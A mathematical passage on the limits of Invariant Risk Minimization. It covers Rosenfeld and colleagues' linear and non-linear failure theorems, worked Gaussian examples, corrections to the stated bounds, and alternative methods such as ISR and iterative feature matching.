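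for some matrices $A$ and $B$, and it ignores the environmental features exactly when $B = 0$. The analysis then needs only one fact about Gaussian classes. If a feature vector has mean $y\,m$ and covariance $\Sigma$ within each class, the best classifier is linear, with coefficients $2\Sigma^{-1}m$ and intercept $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. The optimal invariant predictor therefore gives $z_c$ the coefficients $2\mu_c/\sigma_c^2$.

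### More environments than environmental features

The linear theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues (their Theorem 5.1) has two halves:

- If $E > d_e$ and the environments are not degenerate, every feasible linear featurizer with a non-zero classifier has $B = 0$. The optimal invariant predictor then solves the IRM problem.
- If $E \le d_e$ and the environmental means are linearly independent, some feasible linear featurizer has $B \neq 0$, and its predictor has a lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor. The solution of the IRM problem then uses environmental features.

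The second half is the more surprising one, because the IRM constraint was meant to exclude such featurizers. The proof looks for a direction $p$ of length 1 such that the single number $t = p \cdot z_e$ passes the test. Within each class, $t$ has mean $y\,(p\cdot\mu_e)$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, so its best coefficient in environment $e$ is $2\,(p \cdot \mu_e)/\sigma_e^2$. This coefficient is the same everywhere if

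$$p \cdot \mu_e = \tilde\mu\,\sigma_e^2 \quad \text{for every training environment } e,$$

with one constant $\tilde\mu$. Apart from the scale of $p$, these are $E$ linear equations in $d_e$ unknowns. They have a solution whenever the means are linearly independent, which is possible only for $E \le d_e$.

The featurizer $\Phi(x) = (z_c, t)$ is then feasible. Given the label, $z_c$ and $t$ are independent, so adding $t$ leaves the coefficients of $z_c$ unchanged, and the coefficient of $t$ is $2\tilde\mu$ in every training environment. The best classifier on these features is therefore the same in every training environment, even if the distribution of $t$ differs. It has lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor because it makes optimal use of both $z_c$ and $t$, rather than $z_c$ alone.

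### A worked example

Suppose there is one invariant feature with $\mu_c = 1$ and two environmental features, with balanced labels and all variances equal to 1. The environmental means are $(3,1)$ in the first training environment and $(1,3)$ in the second. The first environmental feature therefore separates the classes well in the first environment and rather poorly in the second.

The direction $p = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ hides this difference. It gives $p \cdot \mu_e = 4/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$ in both environments, so the best classifier on $(z_c, t)$ has the log-odds

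$$2z_c + 5.66\,t = 2z_c + 4\,(z_{e,1} + z_{e,2})$$

in both. Now suppose that a test environment has mean $(-3,-1)$, the reverse of the first training environment.

| Predictor | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy with mean $(-3,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal invariant predictor ($z_c$) | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Feasible predictor with both kinds of feature ($z_c$ and $t$) | 99.9% | 1.0% |
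| Feasible predictor with environmental features only ($t$) | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The predictor in the second row is also the ERM solution. With equal amounts of data from the two environments, the difference $z_{e,1} - z_{e,2}$ has the same distribution in both classes of the pooled data and is unrelated to $z_c$ and $t$, so it does not help prediction. ERM therefore puts equal weight on the two environmental features and gives the same log-odds. No predictor has a lower average training risk than the ERM solution. Since the ERM solution also satisfies the IRM constraint here, it solves the IRM problem exactly, and adding the constraint does not change the solution.

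A third training environment with mean $(2,-1)$ changes this. Write $w$ for the classifier. For a general featurizer the features have class mean $A\mu_c + B\mu_e$ and covariance $\sigma_c^2AA^\top + \sigma_e^2BB^\top$, and $w$ is optimal in environment $e$ if

$$\big(\sigma_c^2 AA^\top + \sigma_e^2 BB^\top\big)\,w = 2A\mu_c + 2B\mu_e.$$

With equal variances, the left side is the same in every environment, so the right side must be too, and $B\mu_e$ cannot vary. For the first two environments, $B$ only has to send the difference of their means, $(2,-2)$, to zero, so the featurizer can still use the sum of the two features. With the third environment, $B$ must also send $(3,1) - (2,-1) = (1,2)$ to zero. The vectors $(2,-2)$ and $(1,2)$ span the plane, so $B = 0$. No feasible featurizer now depends on the environmental features, and the solution of the IRM problem has accuracy 84.1% in all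 environments, including the reversed one.

### A correction to the count

The theorem's first half depends on Rosenfeld and colleagues' "not degenerate" condition, which requires that no environmental mean be an affine combination of the others (a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1). The condition also requires a certain ratio, computed from the variances and the linear relations among the means, to differ between at least two environments.

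As printed, these two conditions cannot both hold when $E > d_e$. At most $d_e + 1$ points in $d_e$ dimensions can satisfy the first condition, so it fails whenever $E \ge d_e + 2$. When $E = d_e + 1$, the means satisfy only one linear relation, up to scale. That relation gives the same ratio for every environment, so the second condition fails.

The matrix equation above shows which conditions work. Suppose that $d_e + 1$ of the means are affinely independent. If all the environmental variances are equal, the argument from the example applies and $d_e + 1$ environments are enough. If the variances differ, a false solution can exist only if $\sigma_e^2$ is an affine function of $\mu_e$ across the training environments. Such a function always exists with $d_e + 1$ environments, just as there is always a line through two points, but with $d_e + 2$ or more it exists only by coincidence.

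The extra environment can matter. Take one invariant feature with $\mu_c = \sigma_c = 1$, one environmental feature and two environments, so that $E = 2 > d_e = 1$. Let the environmental feature have mean 2 and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 3 and variance 3 in the second. The blended feature $3z_c + z_e$ then has these properties within the classes:

| | Class mean | Class variance | Best coefficient | Accuracy |
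|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | $\pm 5$ | 10 | $2\cdot5/10 = 1$ | 94.3% |
| Environment 2 | $\pm 6$ | 12 | $2\cdot6/12 = 1$ | 95.8% |

The blend is feasible and more accurate than the optimal invariant predictor, which reaches 84.1%, but its accuracy drops to 50% in an environment where $z_e$ has mean $-3$. A third environment makes the blend infeasible unless that environment's variance equals $2\mu_e - 3$. With unequal variances, the safe number of environments is therefore $d_e + 2$ rather than $d_e + 1$. This does not change the main conclusion that the number of environments IRM needs grows linearly with the number of environmental features.

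### How bad the false solutions are

A false solution would do little harm if it used only a trace of the environmental features. Rosenfeld and colleagues exclude this reassurance with a second theorem (Theorem 5.3). For $E \le d_e$ and linearly independent means, there is a feasible predictor that uses *only* environmental features, and it makes fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where

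$$\sigma_e\,\tilde\mu > \frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2\,\sigma_e\,\tilde\mu\,\frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c} \ \ge\ \Big|\log\tfrac{\eta}{1-\eta}\Big|.$$

The first condition compares the distance between the two classes along $t$ with their distance along the invariant features, both in standard deviations. The second is easy to meet unless one class is much more common than the other. In the worked example, the first condition is $2.83 > 1$ and the second holds trivially, which is why the last row of the first table shows 99.8%.

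How often the first condition holds depends on $\tilde\mu$, which has no simple formula, so Rosenfeld and colleagues simulated it. They drew the environmental means at random around a common centre, with much more scatter than common trend. With unit variances, the separation along $t$ was close to $\sqrt{d_e - E}$. If the invariant features have a typical separation of $\sqrt{d_c}$, the purely environmental predictor is the better choice until $E$ reaches about $d_e - d_c$. With 100 environmental and 10 invariant features, that would be about 90 environments. The figure depends on the assumed distribution of the means, but a weak common trend was enough to produce it.

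Replacing IRM with REx, which penalises differences in risk, does not help. If the environmental variances are equal, the feature $t$ has the same distribution given the label in every training environment. The false predictor then has the same risk in each environment, so its REx penalty is zero, and its penalised training risk is lower than that of the optimal invariant predictor for any weight on the penalty. If the variances differ, choosing $p$ so that $p\cdot\mu_e$ is proportional to $\sigma_e$ instead of $\sigma_e^2$ gives a purely environmental predictor the same error rate in every environment. This error rate is lower than that of the optimal invariant predictor once the separation is large enough.

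Rosenfeld and colleagues also trained IRM on data from their model with $d_c = 3$, $d_e = 6$ and balanced labels. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy using the invariant features alone, and 99.8% using the environmental features as long as the distribution did not shift. They made five runs with different environmental parameters and tested each on unseen environments, once as drawn and once with the environmental means reversed.

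With up to six environments, IRM behaved essentially like ERM, predicting accurately without the reversal and failing badly with it. With more than six, it did far better under reversal and came close to the optimal invariant predictor. A few runs with exactly six also succeeded, and Rosenfeld and colleagues conjecture that this is because the false solution is then a single point, which the optimiser can miss.

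The threshold appeared roughly at the number of environments given by the theorem, but only after careful tuning. Training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution until tuning produced one combination of penalty weight and learning rate that worked reasonably well in all five runs. The experiment supports the theorem's count of environments, but it is weaker evidence that a user without access to shifted test data would find the right setting.

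### The earlier theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues

Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem for hidden variables concerns regression, with $Y = \gamma\cdot Z_1 + \varepsilon$. The input $X$ is a linear mixture of two hidden vectors, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. The noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1$, but $Z_2$ may correlate with both $Z_1$ and $\varepsilon$ in any way, and the correlations may differ between environments.

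Their condition on the environments is *linear general position*. For a featurizer of rank $r$ on inputs with $d$ columns, it demands

$$E > d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

and, for every non-zero vector $v$, that the $E$ vectors $\mathbb{E}[X^eX^{e\top}]\,v - \mathbb{E}[X^e\varepsilon^e]$ span more than $d - r$ dimensions. Under this condition, a featurizer of rank $r$ that is feasible on the training environments is also invariant on all the others. The covariance matrices that violate the condition form a set of measure zero, so environments with "generic" covariances satisfy it once there are enough of them.

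This theorem assumes less than the Gaussian model. It needs no particular distribution, no causal graph and no special type of intervention. But it usually requires more environments. With nine input columns and a featurizer of rank 3, which matches $d_c = 3$ and $d_e = 6$, it requires more than nine. With 10,000 columns and a featurizer of rank 9, it requires more than 11,000, even if only nine hidden variables generate the columns.

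Rosenfeld and colleagues also object that the theorem does not connect the rank of $\Phi$ to the IRM objective. A featurizer of higher rank needs fewer environments, but nothing in training favours one, and IRMv1 in particular works with a single output. The theorem also leaves open the case of too few environments, which the second half of Theorem 5.1 settles.

Arjovsky and colleagues call their count of required environments pessimistic. In their simulations with ten causal and ten non-causal dimensions and only three training environments, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM, in most settings by orders of magnitude. They suspect that in many problems only a featurizer that extracts the causal features can match the environments. The simulations do not contradict the lower bound for the Gaussian model, because that bound concerns environments whose means point in independent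 directions, while the simulated environments differed only in a single number that set the noise levels. A smaller error in the weights also does not imply exact recovery.

Both proofs rely on each environment removing a degree of freedom, which Rosenfeld and colleagues' Theorem 6.1 shows does not hold for non-linear observation maps. Even in the linear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues doubted that anyone could collect more than $d_e$ environments in practice. In their conference talk, they asked whether stronger assumptions could reduce the number needed to the order of $\sqrt{d_e}$ or even $\log d_e$.

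### Comparing the classes instead of the classifiers

The data in the Gaussian model contain more information than the IRM constraint uses. Within each class, the invariant features have the same mean and covariance in every environment. IRM requires only that the best classifier stay the same, so a feature whose mean and variance both change can still satisfy the constraint if the two changes cancel, as in the blended feature above. Several methods therefore directly compare the feature distributions within each class across environments.

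Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, do so with standard linear algebra. Write the linear observation map as $x = R_c z_c + R_e z_e$. In environment $e$, the examples of the positive class have the mean

$$\bar{x}_e = R_c\,\mu_c + R_e\,\mu_e.$$

The first term is the same everywhere, so the difference between two such means contains only environmental features. Their first algorithm, ISR-Mean, works as follows:

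1. Compute the mean of the positive class in each environment.
2. Find the directions in input space along which these means do not vary at all, using principal component analysis.
3. Project all the data onto these directions, which respond only to $z_c$.
4. Train an ordinary linear classifier on the projected data by ERM.

With unlimited data and $E > d_e$, the result is exactly the optimal invariant predictor, provided that no environmental mean is an affine combination of the others. In the worked example with $x = (z_c, z_{e,1}, z_{e,2})$, the class means in the first two environments are $(1,3,1)$ and $(1,1,3)$. These do not vary along $(1,0,0)$ or $(0,1,1)$, so the false direction from before, $(0,1,1)$, is not ruled out. With the third mean, $(1,2,-1)$, the only direction along which the means do not vary is $(1,0,0)$.

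ISR-Mean thus does not reduce the number of environments needed by much, but it puts no condition on the variances. In the blended example with unequal variances, where IRM failed with two environments, the class means $(1,2)$ and $(1,3)$ differ only in the environmental coordinate, so ISR-Mean recovers $z_c$. It also avoids the non-convex IRM problem, because standard methods reliably solve both the eigenvector computation and the final logistic regression.

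The second algorithm, ISR-Cov, uses covariances and needs only two environments. The covariance within a class is $\sigma_c^2R_cR_c^\top + \sigma_e^2R_eR_e^\top$, and subtracting one environment's from another's leaves

$$\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2 = (\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)\,R_eR_e^\top.$$

The directions this matrix sends to zero are again those that respond only to the invariant features. No method could work with fewer than two environments, because the two kinds of feature cannot be told apart using only one.

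ISR-Cov needs a strong assumption about how environments differ, which is that a change of environment rescales the variance of all the environmental features by the same factor. If one of them kept its variance while the others changed, ISR-Cov would wrongly treat it as invariant. If the two environments have the same variance, as in the worked example, the difference in covariance is zero and the method cannot separate invariant features from environmental ones. When the variances are close, sampling noise can obscure the difference, so Wang and colleagues also give a version that combines many pairs of environments.

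Wang and colleagues tested both algorithms on synthetic linear problems designed by the inventors of IRM, with five invariant and five environmental features, 10,000 examples per environment and between two and ten environments. Over 50 repetitions, ISR-Mean matched the optimal invariant predictor once $E$ exceeded 5. ISR-Cov matched it from $E = 2$ on the problems with unequal variances. IRMv1 and the other methods tested needed more environments. Because these problems closely follow the assumed model, the results are stronger evidence that the algebra is correct than that it is relevant to real data. For images and text, Wang and colleagues apply the algorithms to features from a pretrained neural network, which the theorems do not cover.

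Wang and Balasubramaniam (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, extend the idea to problems with $k$ classes, where about $d_e/k + 1$ environments are enough. Each class has its own mean in each environment, so a single environment can reveal several environmental directions. Their regression version needs $d_e + 1$ environments.

All these algorithms need the invariant features to have the same mean or covariance within each class in every environment. This requirement is stricter than IRM's premise and can fail when the mix of inputs changes. For example, if one country has a higher proportion of calves among its cows than another, the average shape of a cow differs between them, and a method that looks for constant class means would discard useful information about shape.

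### A logarithmic number of environments

Iterative feature matching extends the comparison of class distributions to a richer model. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, keep the Gaussian classes and the linear observation map but allow the environmental features to have any covariance matrix plus a random part:

$$\Sigma_e = \bar\Sigma_e + G_eG_e^\top.$$

An adversary may choose $\bar\Sigma_e$, subject to a bound on its size. The entries of $G_e$ are independent standard normal variables, drawn afresh for each environment. This randomness prevents the adversary from making the covariances match along any environmental direction.

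The algorithm divides the training environments into small groups and uses a different group in each round. In each round it finds the largest set of directions along which the class distributions of that group have the same second moments, and projects the data onto them. Later rounds search only within the directions kept so far. The algorithm stops when the number of remaining dimensions equals the number of invariant features, which the user has to know in advance.

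The invariant features pass every round. A combination of environmental features may match across one small group by chance, but it is unlikely to match across the next group, whose covariances are independent. Chen and colleagues show that each round removes at least about half of the remaining environmental dimensions, with high probability. Ten halvings reduce 1,000 dimensions to about one. The number of rounds therefore grows like $\log d_e$, and so does the number of environments, apart from further logarithmic factors omitted from the theorem's stated bound. The algorithm then returns the optimal invariant predictor with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast in $d_e$.

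One might suspect that the random covariances simply make the problem easier for every method. Chen and colleagues prove that this is not so for IRM. As long as $E \le d_e$ and the means are linearly independent, there is a non-zero direction $u$ with

$$u^\top\Sigma_e\,u = u^\top\mu_e \quad \text{in every training environment,}$$

and the best coefficient on the feature $u \cdot z_e$ is then the same in all of them. For each environment, the vectors $u$ that satisfy this equation form an ellipsoid through the origin. When $d_e$ such ellipsoids cross cleanly in $d_e$ dimensions, they meet in an even number of points, so the origin cannot be the only one.

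ERM does no better. In some cases with $E \le d_e$, any linear classifier whose accuracy exceeds a certain threshold in all training environments has an error rate of at least 50% in every test environment with reversed means. This threshold can be barely above chance when environmental features far outnumber invariant ones.

The number of environments needed therefore grows linearly because of the IRM constraint, not because fewer environments contain too little information. Chen and colleagues mention a simple algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments under their assumption, but they call it extremely brittle. Subtracting covariance matrices, as ISR-Cov does, would also work in principle, since the difference between two such random matrices is almost certainly invertible on the environmental features.

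Iterative feature matching had the highest test accuracy of the methods compared in an experiment with 3 invariant features, 32 environmental features and 1,000 examples from each of 3 to 15 environments. CORAL, an older method that also matches feature means and covariances, came closer to it than ERM or IRM did. The covariances came from the assumed random model, so the experiment does not test environments that differ in a more structured way. For example, two hospitals that differ only in their scanner might have identical covariances along most environmental directions, and matching would then keep those directions.

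In 2021, Ahuja and colleagues proposed combining IRM's invariance constraint with an *information bottleneck*, a preference for features that carry as little information as possible. This addition is meant mainly for problems in which the invariant features already contain all the information about the label. The Gaussian model is not such a problem, because $z_e$ adds information about $y$ even when $z_c$ is known, which makes the false solutions attractive.

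### When the environment changes the observation map

So far, the environments have changed the distribution of the hidden variables, while the observation map stayed fixed. A recent result reverses this. *Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS* starts from hospital records, where two patients in the same condition can have very different entries because their hospitals use different coding systems. Its model for the input in environment $e$ is

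$$X^e = L\,F_c^e + M^e F_h^e + U^e.$$

The factors $F_c$ enter the record through a matrix $L$ shared by all environments. The factors $F_h$ enter through a matrix $M^e$ that depends on the environment. The term $U^e$ is noise. The joint distribution of the factors may change freely between environments, subject to some regularity conditions. "Invariant" therefore refers here to how a factor appears in the data, and a stable relation between the relevant factors and the outcome is a separate assumption.

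Two conditions identify the invariant factors. First, the directions in input space that the factors can reach in *every* environment must be exactly those that belong to $L$. Second, $F_c$ and $F_h$ must be uncorrelated within each environment. Without noise, the input covariances then determine $F_c$ up to one invertible linear transformation shared by all environments. This step does not require labels.

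A small example shows why two environments can be enough. The invariant factor appears in the first of three columns, and the other factor appears in column 2 in environment 1 and in column 3 in environment 2. The data from environment 1 fill the plane of columns 1 and 2, and those from environment 2 fill the plane of columns 1 and 3, so the two planes meet only along column 1. ATLAS, the paper's algorithm, finds such an intersection by averaging the projections onto the two planes. In the example, the average multiplies column 1 by 1 and the other two columns by ½, so only the shared direction keeps its full length. The same calculation works for many factors at once if the differences between the two environments affect all of them.

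The first condition fails completely in the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues. The observation map in that model is the same in every environment, so the environmental features map to the same directions everywhere and the intersection contains them all. ATLAS would keep every feature. Its guarantee therefore applies to a different kind of change and does not improve on Rosenfeld and colleagues' lower bound. The ATLAS paper proves that the two conditions are necessary and sufficient within its noiseless model, and notes that observational data alone cannot refute them. A user has to justify them from knowledge of how the data arose.

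Using only the invariant factors may waste information, because some of the factors $F_h$ may also have a stable relation to the outcome. The inputs determine these factors only up to a linear transformation that differs between environments, so a coefficient learned in one environment can't be used in another. ATLAS uses *auxiliary labels* to align the factors across environments. These labels are noisy stand-ins for the outcome that depend only on the relevant factors, in the same way in every environment. With enough of them, the method can transfer the full predictive signal.

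In general no single linear map extracts the invariant factors in all environments, because the map has to cancel the local contribution of $F_h$. Unlike IRM, ATLAS therefore needs a sample of unlabelled records from a new hospital before it can make predictions there. It also needs auxiliary labels if it is to use more than the invariant factors.

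## Hidden variables with a non-linear observation map: the 2020 failure theorem

In the linear case, each environment removes a degree of freedom because a linear featurizer applies the same matrix $B$ to every input, including inputs far from any training data. Undoing a non-linear observation map requires a non-linear featurizer, which can use $z_e$ in one region and ignore it in another. Each environment then constrains the featurizer only where its data lie.

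Having enough environments can still be sufficient if the data cover the whole input space. In the two-sign problem of Kamath and colleagues, shape and colour give only four possible inputs, and every environment produces all of them. Two environments with different colour reliability are then enough to exclude every featurizer that is not invariant, even a non-linear one. When the hidden variables are continuous and have many dimensions, however, the data from a few hundred environments fill only a minute part of the space.

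When Arjovsky and colleagues proposed IRM, they asked whether some non-invariant predictors would avoid both a high training risk and the invariance penalty. In Theorem 6.1, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct one that very nearly does. The theorem concerns penalised IRM rather than the exact constraint, because the optimal linear classifier is hard to determine when the features are non-linear.

### Balls around the training means

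The hidden variables follow the Gaussian model of the linear case, but the observation map $f$ may now be any injective function, and the featurizer may contain the inverse of $f$. For simplicity, every environmental variance is assumed to be 1.

The construction uses a fact about Gaussian data in many dimensions. The squared distance between $z_e$ and its class mean $y\mu_e$ is $d_e$ on average, with a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{2d_e}$. With $d_e = 100$, nearly every input lies at a distance between 8 and 12 from its class mean. A ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$ around the mean, with $\epsilon$ somewhat above 1, contains almost all the data of that class. Each environment needs two balls, one around $\mu_e$ for class $+1$ and one around $-\mu_e$ for class $-1$. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the union of all $2E$ balls. The featurizer is

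$$\Phi_\epsilon(x) = \begin{cases} (z_c,\ 0) & \text{if } z_e \in \mathcal{B},\\ (z_c,\ z_e) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The final classifier keeps the optimal invariant predictor's intercept $w_0$ and its coefficients $w_c$ on the invariant features. It adds coefficients $w_{\text{ERM}}$ on the environmental features, chosen to minimise the average training loss with $w_c$ and $w_0$ fixed.

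Inside the balls, the environmental features are zero, so this "ball predictor" gives the same output as the optimal invariant predictor. Outside them, it gives the same output as ERM, which in this theorem means a logistic regression on the true hidden variables. That model is more restricted than a neural network trained on pooled data.

### The four claims

Write $p$ for the bound

$$p = \exp\!\big\{-d_e \min(\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big\}.$$

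For any $\epsilon > 1$, Theorem 6.1 makes four claims about the ball predictor:

1. Its average penalty $\frac{1}{E}\sum_e \|\nabla_w R^e\|^2$ is of order $p^2\big(c_\epsilon d_e + \overline{\|\mu\|^2}\big)$, where $c_\epsilon$ depends only on $\epsilon$ and $\overline{\|\mu\|^2}$ is the average squared length of the training means.
2. It equals the optimal invariant predictor on at least a fraction $1-p$ of the training distribution, and equals ERM on the rest.
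3. Suppose a test environment has a mean $\mu_{\text{test}}$ far from all the training means and their negatives, in the sense that for some $\delta > 0$
$$\|\mu_{\text{test}} - y\mu_e\| \ \ge\ (\sqrt{\epsilon} + \delta)\sqrt{d_e} \quad \text{for every training environment } e \text{ and } y = \pm 1.$$
Then it equals ERM on at least a fraction $1-q$ of the test distribution, where $q = \frac{2E}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\delta}\,e^{-\delta^2}$.
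4. Suppose also that Assumption 1 (below) holds, that $\mu_{\text{test}} = -\sum_e \alpha_e\mu_e$ for some coefficients $\alpha_e$, and that
$$\sum_e \alpha_e\|\mu_e\|^2 \ \ge\ \frac{\|\mu_c\|^2/\sigma_c^2 + |w_0|/2 + \sigma_{\text{ERM}}}{1-\gamma}.$$
Then its error rate in the test environment exceeds $0.975 - q$.

The quantity $\sigma_{\text{ERM}} = \sqrt{\sigma_c^2\|w_c\|^2 + \|w_{\text{ERM}}\|^2}$ is the standard deviation of ERM's log-odds within a class. Assumption 1 requires a number $0 \le \gamma < 1$ such that

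$$w_{\text{ERM}}\cdot\mu_e \ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,2\|\mu_e\|^2 \quad \text{for every training environment } e.$$

An environment's own best coefficients, $2\mu_e$, would make the left side exactly $2\|\mu_e\|^2$. The assumption requires a single average classifier to be reasonably predictive in each environment. Only the fourth claim uses this assumption. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider it natural because people use IRM when ERM does well in training but fails to generalise.

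The second claim is the easiest to prove. The squared distance from $z_e$ to its class mean follows a chi-squared distribution with $d_e$ degrees of freedom, and by a standard tail bound it exceeds $\epsilon d_e$ with probability at most $p$. Including the balls of the other environments can only reduce this probability.

The first claim follows from the derivative of the logistic loss with respect to one coefficient, which is the average of the feature's value times the error in the predicted probability. Inside the balls, the environmental features are zero and contribute nothing. The set $\mathcal{B}$ is also symmetric about the origin, so whether $z_e$ lies in it is independent of the label, and the coefficients on $z_c$ remain optimal there. Outside the balls, this error is at most 1. The whole gradient is therefore at most $p$ times the typical size of the features outside, and squaring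 it gives a factor of $p^2$. In Lemma D.1, Rosenfeld and colleagues treat the gradient for $z_c$ as exactly zero. This is not quite right outside the balls, but the missing term is also of order $p$, so the bound keeps its form.

The proof of the third claim uses, for each ball, the plane that touches it on the side facing $\mu_{\text{test}}$, at right angles to the line from $\mu_{\text{test}}$ to the ball's centre. The ball lies beyond this plane, and the plane is at least $\delta\sqrt{d_e}$ away from $\mu_{\text{test}}$, so a test input can fall into the ball only if its noise along that line exceeds $\delta\sqrt{d_e}$. Summing the probability of this over the $2E$ balls bounds the fraction of test inputs on which the ball predictor can differ from ERM.

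The printed value of $q$ is much larger than this argument requires. The noise along a single line has variance 1, but the proof of Lemma D.2 uses variance $d_e$. With the correct variance, the bound becomes

$$q' = 2E\,F(-\delta\sqrt{d_e}),$$

where $F$ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. The printed bound remains valid for $d_e \ge 2$, so the slip understates the result. With 200 environments and $d_e = 100$, the printed formula needs a distance of about 51 from the training means to bring $q$ down to $10^{-4}$ when $\epsilon = 2$. The corrected one needs about 19, not far beyond the radius of 14.1.

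The fourth claim concerns the log-odds that ERM assigns in the test environment. For class $+1$ they are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{ERM}}$ and mean

$$\frac{2\|\mu_c\|^2}{\sigma_c^2} + w_{\text{ERM}}\cdot\mu_{\text{test}} + w_0.$$

By Assumption 1, the middle term is at most $-2(1-\gamma)\sum_e\alpha_e\|\mu_e\|^2$, and the condition on the $\alpha_e$ then puts the mean at least two standard deviations below zero. So with probability at least 0.977, the log-odds are negative and the prediction is wrong. The ball predictor differs from ERM on at most a fraction $q$ of the inputs, which gives the stated error. The argument needs the $\alpha_e$ to be non-negative, but the theorem does not include this condition.

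The full version, Theorem D.3, allows the environmental variances to differ. Each ball then has radius $\sigma_e\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$, the required distance grows by the factor $\sigma_e$, and $e^{-\delta^2}$ becomes $e^{-k\delta^2}$, where $k$ is the smallest ratio of a training variance to the test variance. In the fourth claim, replacing $\sigma_{\text{ERM}}$ with $c\,\sigma_{\text{ERM}}$ in the condition gives an error of at least $F(2c) - q$ for any $c$, provided $\sigma_{\text{ERM}}$ is computed with the test variance. The bound on the penalty gains a factor $\exp(2\epsilon\sigma_{\max}^2)$, where $\sigma_{\max}^2$ is the largest training variance. This factor comes from applying a Gaussian tail formula without dividing by the standard deviation, and a more careful calculation removes it.

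Rosenfeld and colleagues say the same proof works beyond Gaussian data, for any distribution that concentrates sufficiently around its mean, and for arbitrary covariances.

### An example with more environments than features

This example has $E = 200$ training environments and $d_e = 100$ environmental features, so $E is well above the number that would be enough for a linear $f$ with equal variances. The training means are $\mu_e = b + g_e$, where $b$ is a fixed vector of norm 30 and $g_e$ is standard Gaussian noise in each coordinate. There is one invariant feature, with $\mu_c = \sigma_c = 1$, and the labels are balanced, so the optimal invariant predictor is right 84.1% of the time in every environment.

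With $\epsilon = 2$, the balls have radius $\sqrt{200} \approx 14.1$ and

$$p = e^{-12.5} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{-6}.$$

The ball predictor thus differs from the optimal invariant predictor on at most about 4 training inputs per million. This bound is loose, since the exact chi-squared tail is close to one in 80 million. The penalty is below $10^{-7}$.

Now let the test mean be $-3$ times the average of the training means, which is close to $-3b$. Its typical distance from a ball centre $-\mu_e$ is about 61, and the nearest of the 200 such centres is about 58 away. The separation condition therefore holds with $\delta \approx 4.4$, and the printed formula gives

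$$q = \frac{400}{\sqrt{\pi}\cdot 4.4}\,e^{-19.4} \approx 2\times 10^{-7}.$$

The corrected formula gives a number below $10^{-400}$. In this test environment, the ball predictor is ERM for all practical purposes.

ERM's error there depends on its coefficients, $w_{\text{ERM}}$. The pooled environmental features of class $+1$ are roughly Gaussian with mean $b$ and variance 2 in each coordinate, one unit from the noise within environments and one from the scatter of the means. The coefficients are therefore roughly $b$, and Assumption 1 holds for $\gamma = 0.6$. In the condition for the fourth claim, every $\alpha_e$ is $3/200$, so the left side is about 3,000 and the right side about 78. The log-odds for class $+1$ should be positive, but they have mean $2 - 2{,}700$ and standard deviation 30, so their mean is about 90 standard deviations below zero. The error rate is 100% to any practical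 precision.

The table compares the three predictors in several environments. The entries for a new mean come from averaging over random draws of that mean.

| Environmental mean | Optimal invariant predictor | ERM | Ball predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| a training mean $\mu_e$ | 84.1% | 100% | 84.1% |
| a new mean, drawn like the training means | 84.1% | 100% | about 96% |
| the reverse of a training mean, $-\mu_e$ | 84.1% | 0% | 84.1% |
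| the reverse of a new mean | 84.1% | 0% | about 20% |
| about $-3b$ | 84.1% | 0% | 0% |

The third row contradicts the informal version of the theorem, which gives the predictor "almost 0 accuracy" whenever the environmental correlations are reversed. The predictor fails only if the test data are also far from the training data. If a test environment exactly reverses a training mean, the two classes swap balls, so class $+1$ lies in the ball around $-\mu_e$. The featurizer still ignores $z_e$ there, so the predictor is as good as the optimal invariant one.

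The distance needed is modest, however. A new mean drawn like the training ones is typically 14.1 away from each of them. The squared distance from one of its inputs to a training mean is about $200 + 100 = 300$, while the squared radius of a ball is 200. About three quarters of the inputs fall outside all the balls. In the fourth row, this is enough to make the predictor fail even though the separation condition, which is sufficient for failure but not necessary, does not hold.

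### A gain of order $p$ against a penalty of order $p^2$

The theorem proves that a bad predictor with a tiny penalty exists. Whether this predictor has a lower penalised IRM objective than the optimal invariant predictor depends on the penalty weight $\lambda$. The optimal invariant predictor has zero penalty, but the ball predictor has a lower risk wherever ERM does better outside the balls.

Let $p'$ be the true fraction of training inputs outside the balls, $G$ the average reduction in loss on those inputs, and $Cp'^2$ a bound on the penalty. The ball predictor has the lower objective if

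$$G\,p' > \lambda\,C\,p'^2, \qquad \text{that is, if} \quad \lambda < \frac{G}{C\,p'}.$$

In the example, the optimal invariant predictor has an average logistic loss of about 0.36, and ERM has almost none outside the balls, so $G \approx 0.36$. The average squared length of the features, which serves as $C$, is about 1,200. With the bound $p' \le 3.7\times10^{-6}$, the ball predictor has a lower penalised objective than the optimal invariant predictor for every $\lambda$ up to about 80. With the exact chi-squared tail, this holds up to about 25,000. This range of $\lambda$ grows exponentially with $d_e$ because $p'$ shrinks exponentially, so raising the penalty by a fixed factor does not solve the problem in high dimensions.

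But the gap between the two objectives also shrinks, to at most about one part in a million in this example. The comparison does not show that either predictor minimises the objective, and in fact neither does. The vector $b$ is so long that ERM makes almost no errors in any training environment, and the gradient vanishes where predictions are both confident and correct. Plain ERM therefore has almost zero risk and almost zero penalty, so its objective is lower than that of the other two predictors for any $\lambda$ usable in practice.

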